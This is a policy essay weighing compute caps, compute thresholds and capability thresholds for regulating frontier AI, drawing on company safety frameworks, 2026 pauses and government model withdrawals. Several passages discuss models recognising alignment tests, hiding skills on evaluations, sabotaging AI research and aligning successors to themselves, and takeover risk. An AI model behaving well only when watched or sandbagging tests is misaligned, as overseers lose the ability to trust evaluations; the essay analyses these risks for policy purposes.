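Epoch AI suggests that governments could regulate the organisation instead of the model. Regulators would then not have to decide exactly which computations went into which model. The states' revenue tests partly do this, but they apply only to companies that have also trained, or started to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations.

Revenue is a weak guide to danger. A startup could spend $150 million of its investors' money on a 10²⁶-operation training run before it had anything to sell. It would still have to report incidents, but it would be exempt from the safety framework requirement, the audits and California's fines. A test based on research spending or total compute would cover it.

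According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original version of New York's law covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. The cost test would have dealt with the startup, but cheaper chips would have weakened it. If the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every 2.5 years, a training run that costs $150 million today would cost less than $100 million in about a year and a half.

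A broader rule could cover everything a large developer makes, including models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations and the experiments that use most of its research compute. Its main weakness is that a small company might make a dangerous model with little compute by distilling a larger one, so regulators would still need some way to examine individual models.

### What a mistake costs

Suppose a company with $600 million in revenue, and no earlier model above the threshold, trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It has no duties under any of the three state laws, though 12% more compute would have brought it under all of them. If the model is dangerous, the public lacks one layer of scrutiny, including the published risk assessment and the incident reports, but the company's own tests and user monitoring may still prevent harm. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would have allowed the same dangerous model,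 and so would have failed completely.

GPT-4 is above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored three times as high on Aaron Scher's index but is below the threshold, unless the stages missing from its compute estimate would raise the total more than 2.6-fold. The Act lets the Commission correct this by designating DeepSeek's model, the stronger of the two, whereas a simple cap at the same level would have banned GPT-4 and allowed DeepSeek's.

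A compute threshold set too low also does more harm as a cap than as a filter, because the cap forbids useful systems altogether. The filter makes harmless developers pay for tests and paperwork, which Ball thinks could be a substantial burden if it covered much of the industry.

Some invented figures show how this affects where each limit belongs. Let q be the chance that a model of a given size is dangerous. Suppose a dangerous model does $1 trillion of harm on average, a model is otherwise worth $2 billion, and scrutiny costs $2 million and prevents a tenth of the harm. Then

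- scrutiny is worthwhile if q × 0.1 × $1 trillion > $2 million, so q must be above 1 in 50,000
- a ban is worthwhile if q × $1 trillion > $2 billion, so q must be above 1 in 500

On cost alone, a cap should therefore be set higher than the threshold at which a filter triggers review. But if developers train 100 models just below the cap, each with an independent 1 in 500 chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one is dangerous is about 18%. A cap meant to guarantee safety would have to be much lower, and would then ban many models that are probably harmless. This helps explain why MIRI's proposed ceiling is so low.

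The choice between a threshold and a cap also depends on premise 1, that other safeguards become unreliable above some level of capability. A threshold is useful if the scrutiny it triggers leads developers to make dangerous models safe enough. If no available safeguard can make them safe enough, early notice helps only if somebody can stop the training. The three state laws don't give officials the power to stop a training run on the grounds that it looks dangerous.

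## Do thresholds based on capability work better?

People fear models that can help make a weapon, break into critical systems or take over AI research, and compute is only a proxy for those abilities. A capability threshold applies to the abilities themselves, so it would cover a dangerous model that took little compute to train and exempt a huge one that was harmless.

### How a capability threshold works

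Setting a capability threshold involves describing a dangerous ability, choosing tests to stand in for it, deciding what results would count as reaching it, and attaching a consequence. The consequence may be a duty, such as stronger security, or a halt.

Nobody can test a model before it exists, so a model may pass the threshold between rounds of testing. If time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it roughly triples in six months. A threshold therefore needs either frequent tests or a wide margin below the dangerous level. Anthropic used to require a sixfold buffer, but dropped it in October 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. It then required a full assessment after every fourfold rise in effective compute or every six months of post-training improvements.

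### What the companies promise

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic made a broad commitment to pause, promising not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It dropped the unconditional promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. At the threshold for automated research, Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, and risk reports that outsiders review. The industry recommendation is much stricter. A developer should make a strong argument that neither state-backed thieves nor its own staff could use the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause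 one by itself. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that standard unilaterally.

It still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has a model that can automate AI research, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
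- **Every competitor is careful.** It has strong evidence that all rivals with such models can make that argument. It will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither promise covers a close race with a careless rival, which is when a binding commitment would matter most. Anthropic says it made the change because, if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That is a fair objection to a unilateral pause, but it is also a reason for a government to apply the same threshold to every developer.

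The definition of automated research has changed too. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the old threshold, but admitted that this was getting harder to rule out and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It rewrote the threshold two weeks later. In April, it clarified that a "doubling" meant twice the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not twice the productivity of researchers. In July, it added that AI doesn't cross the threshold merely by making up for a slowdown elsewhere.

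A model now reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at up to five times their cost, or if AI seems to have doubled the rate of progress and further acceleration looks likely. The doubling is measured against both the fastest sustained progress seen without much help from AI and the progress Anthropic would now expect without that help.

METR estimated in October that the rate of progress on well-specified tasks had doubled, with about 80% of the speed-up due to AI. Without AI, progress would have been 1.2 times the old rate, so AI made it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, which is below the threshold. But METR would not have been surprised by a threefold speed-up, and the same calculation then gives 2.1, which is above it. The estimate is therefore too uncertain to show whether the threshold has been crossed, and well-specified tasks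 may not represent AI capabilities as a whole.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The framework commits OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Of the three companies' policies, this comes closest to an automatic pause, but OpenAI can end it by writing the standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, noted that the company had not yet written it. An internal safety group advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision.

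The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels". When a model reaches one of these levels, the company reviews the case for its safety before releasing it. For some levels of AI research ability, the company also reviews the case before large-scale internal use. Reaching a level does not automatically halt training.

### What happened when models got there

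On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical cyber rating for Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) said the company was pausing internal work with Astra that didn't meet new security requirements. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published 11 days later, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller runs continued. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much compute as the work it monitored.

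OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model that month. The framework had therefore helped to slow development and redirect resources to security, but it had not stopped development for long. OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face incident, so the framework wasn't the only cause of these changes. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its Critical levels, most of which dated from 2023. Experience with such models is a good reason to revise a rule, but revising it at that point also lets a company weaken it just when following it would be a burden.

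In November, Amodei said Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers weren't good enough, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The company had also limited employees' use of one model while improving monitoring. These delays show that a company may stop for safety reasons even without a commitment that requires it to.

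OpenAI has proposed a series of shared capability thresholds, with developers showing adequate safeguards at each one before going further, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The proposal doesn't specify the threshold or how a developer would pass.

### Limiting which models may do AI research

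A government could instead adopt the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule, under which companies could sell a new model immediately but not use it for AI research until nine months after its training. Auditors would have to decide which tasks count as AI research, but they wouldn't need to measure how capable or dangerous a model is.

The rule would tighten automatically as progress sped up. A model nine months behind the frontier has about 41% of the frontier's time horizon if time horizon doubles every seven months, but only about 18% if it doubles every 3.6 months. The rule would therefore be a mild constraint if self-improvement were slow. The public would normally see each model before it began helping with research, and models would have to wait longer for a chance to sabotage that research or align their successors to themselves. However, the rule wouldn't stop a company from training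 a model that was dangerous in other ways.

Amodei proposes a shorter waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that superintelligence would be delayed by about four months with a 60-day wait and by 37 days with Anthropic's 14-day one. The delays are short because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of takeoff, so they don't independently confirm each other.

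### Limiting the assessed risk

The AI Futures Project would prefer a ceiling on assessed risk if governments could carry it out well. Several assessors with employee-level access would each estimate the existential risk from a company's work over a coming period, and the average estimate would have to stay below a limit such as 1% a month.

A 1% risk is far higher than other industries accept. The project points out that US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It derives the 1% limit from three companies and a total takeover risk of about 40%, which it thinks strict regulation could achieve. If each company ran a 1% risk every month, the total would be about 42% after 18 months, which is how long the project estimates a full-speed takeoff would last. A slower takeoff might last 30 months, which would bring the total to about 60%. To keep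 the total at 40% over 30 months, the monthly limit would have to average about 0.6%.

The main argument for a risk limit is that it would let a company advance quickly while each step was fairly safe, then make it slow down as the steps became more dangerous. Most of the delay from a fixed cap on research compute comes while models are relatively weak. Suppose an early improvement carries a 0.1% risk and a later one carries 5%. A 1% monthly limit would allow ten of the early improvements each month, while a single later one would use up five months' allowance. A company could also earn permission to move faster by using safer methods, such as keeping a model's reasoning readable, or by withdrawing a model that misbehaved.

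The project admits that the rule would be easier to abuse or get wrong than a compute limit. Companies would press assessors for low estimates, and a government could use a biased assessment to punish a company it disliked without anyone being able to prove the bias. A misreported compute share is easier to expose. Assessors might also neglect dangers outside the company, such as a foreign government stealing its methods.

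By late November, one of the group's own writers thought these problems were serious enough to rule out a related approach for now. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) considers a regime in which auditors halt a company's development if it fails to convince them that a model is safe. He expects commercial pressure and immature methods to lead to official approval of dangerous work. He compares the plan to braking only near the edge of a cliff, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. He would rather restrict which models can do AI research, or cap the compute used for it, while researchers develop a science of risk assessment.

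Amodei prefers to block models that lack adequate safeguards, because this gives companies a reason to make safer ones. Both men have a point, since a compute cap doesn't reward a developer for making a safer model, but a risk limit rewards the right models only if assessors can tell which are safer.

### Why passing a test has become weaker evidence

Tests can still give convincing evidence of danger. OpenAI has rated both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that both models had compromised its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run, although nobody had deliberately built in a way to do so. The models' safeguards were off, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access, so the result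 doesn't show that they could beat an alert security team. AISI nevertheless thinks the result supports the Critical rating.

Good behaviour in a test is a poorer guide to behaviour elsewhere if the model suspects it is being tested, because it may behave better than it would in ordinary use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This doesn't prove that Mythos 5.2 behaved better as a result, but it makes reassuring results harder to trust.

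Suppose one model in five is unsafe, and a test fails 90% of the unsafe models and 5% of the safe ones. A model that passes has a 2.6% chance of being unsafe, and one that fails has an 82% chance. Now suppose models recognise the test, and this cuts the failure rate by four-fifths for safe and unsafe models alike. A model that fails still has an 82% chance of being unsafe, but one that passes now has a 17% chance, only slightly below the 20% before testing.

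Tests of ability have a similar weakness because a model can hide a skill, although it can't fake a working attack on software it doesn't know how to break. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect deliberate underperformance by training the model further on the tested task, and by using AI to search the company's work for signs that it had trained the model to hide its skills. Showing that a model is unwilling to misuse a skill is harder, because its willingness may depend on whether it thinks anyone is watching.

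### The models that Washington withdrew

The US government has already acted against particular models. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to develop classified tests of AI cyber capabilities and design a voluntary framework for advanced models, according to EM360Tech (2026). Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

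The department used export controls, not a capability threshold the government had published in advance. The June order disclaims any licensing requirement, although Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, The Information reported.

The episode shows that a government can get a model off the market quickly without new legislation. But it gives other developers little idea of which abilities would lead to a withdrawal, or what they would have to do to reverse one. It also affected existing models, and withdrawing a model from customers doesn't delete its weights. Leicht (2026) warns in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that if nobody works out good ways to slow AI now, policymakers will adopt a flawed one later.

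### How the three kinds of limit compare

| | Compute cap | Compute threshold in law | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it binds | Before a run passes the limit | When a run passes the threshold or is about to; training may continue | When tests find the ability or can't rule it out |
| What somebody must observe | Chips and the operations in each run | Training compute, usually from the developer's records | What the model can do and how well its safeguards work |
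| How it ages | Better methods allow stronger models under it | It misses more capable models that need less compute | The ability stays relevant, but tests become too easy or too recognisable |
| How it fails | A dangerous model needs less compute, or somebody hides a run | A dangerous model escapes scrutiny | Tests miss the ability, or the company changes the threshold |
| Who decides | Governments, with inspectors | Legislators and regulators | Mostly company leaders today; a public agency could |

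The three can work together because they fail in different ways. A compute threshold can identify which models need testing, as Anthropic's old schedule did inside the company. A government can use the test results to judge whether its cap is too loose. Inspectors can enforce a halt by checking that chips have stopped training, which is easier than checking that a model has stopped improving. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic plans a framework on the pace of development by mid-January, and it accepted in its October roadmap that rules against dangerous deployment may need a rule on pace as well.

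Compute caps and capability thresholds compete when a government treats one as a reason to do without the other. A company might argue that a cap is unnecessary because it will stop scaling when its models reach a dangerous capability. That argument holds only if tests detect the capability in time, safeguards work once it appears, and the company stops if the safeguards fail.

### Can people rely on other safeguards?

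According to premise 1, developers can't show that their safeguards are adequate once AI passes some level of capability. A strict capability threshold doesn't require anyone to decide in advance whether this is true. Developers who can show that their safeguards are adequate at each new level continue after a delay. If the premise is true, they eventually reach a level where they can't, and the threshold becomes a pause. The difficulty is that an assessor must be willing to refuse permission, perhaps for years, when the evidence is inconclusive.

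The case for premise 1 is weaker for misuse than for loss of control. A developer can pay people to attack its misuse safeguards, count how often they succeed, and hold a model back until the results improve, as Anthropic did in November. Determined attackers may still find weaknesses the testers missed, but the developer gets useful feedback. For loss of control, much of the evidence comes from tests in which the model may recognise that it is being tested. Constant monitoring of the kind OpenAI introduced in August depends less on how a model behaves in tests, but nobody has shown that it would catch misbehaviour by a model much more capable than today's.

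Westover thinks nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, while Amodei believes that careful developers can make the risks very small. The 2026 evidence supports a limited version of premise 1, which is that developers can't yet demonstrate that their safeguards against loss of control are reliable for the most capable models. It doesn't show that reliable safeguards are impossible or identify the capability level at which the existing ones would fail, so a government that sets a cap because of premise 1 still has to guess that level.
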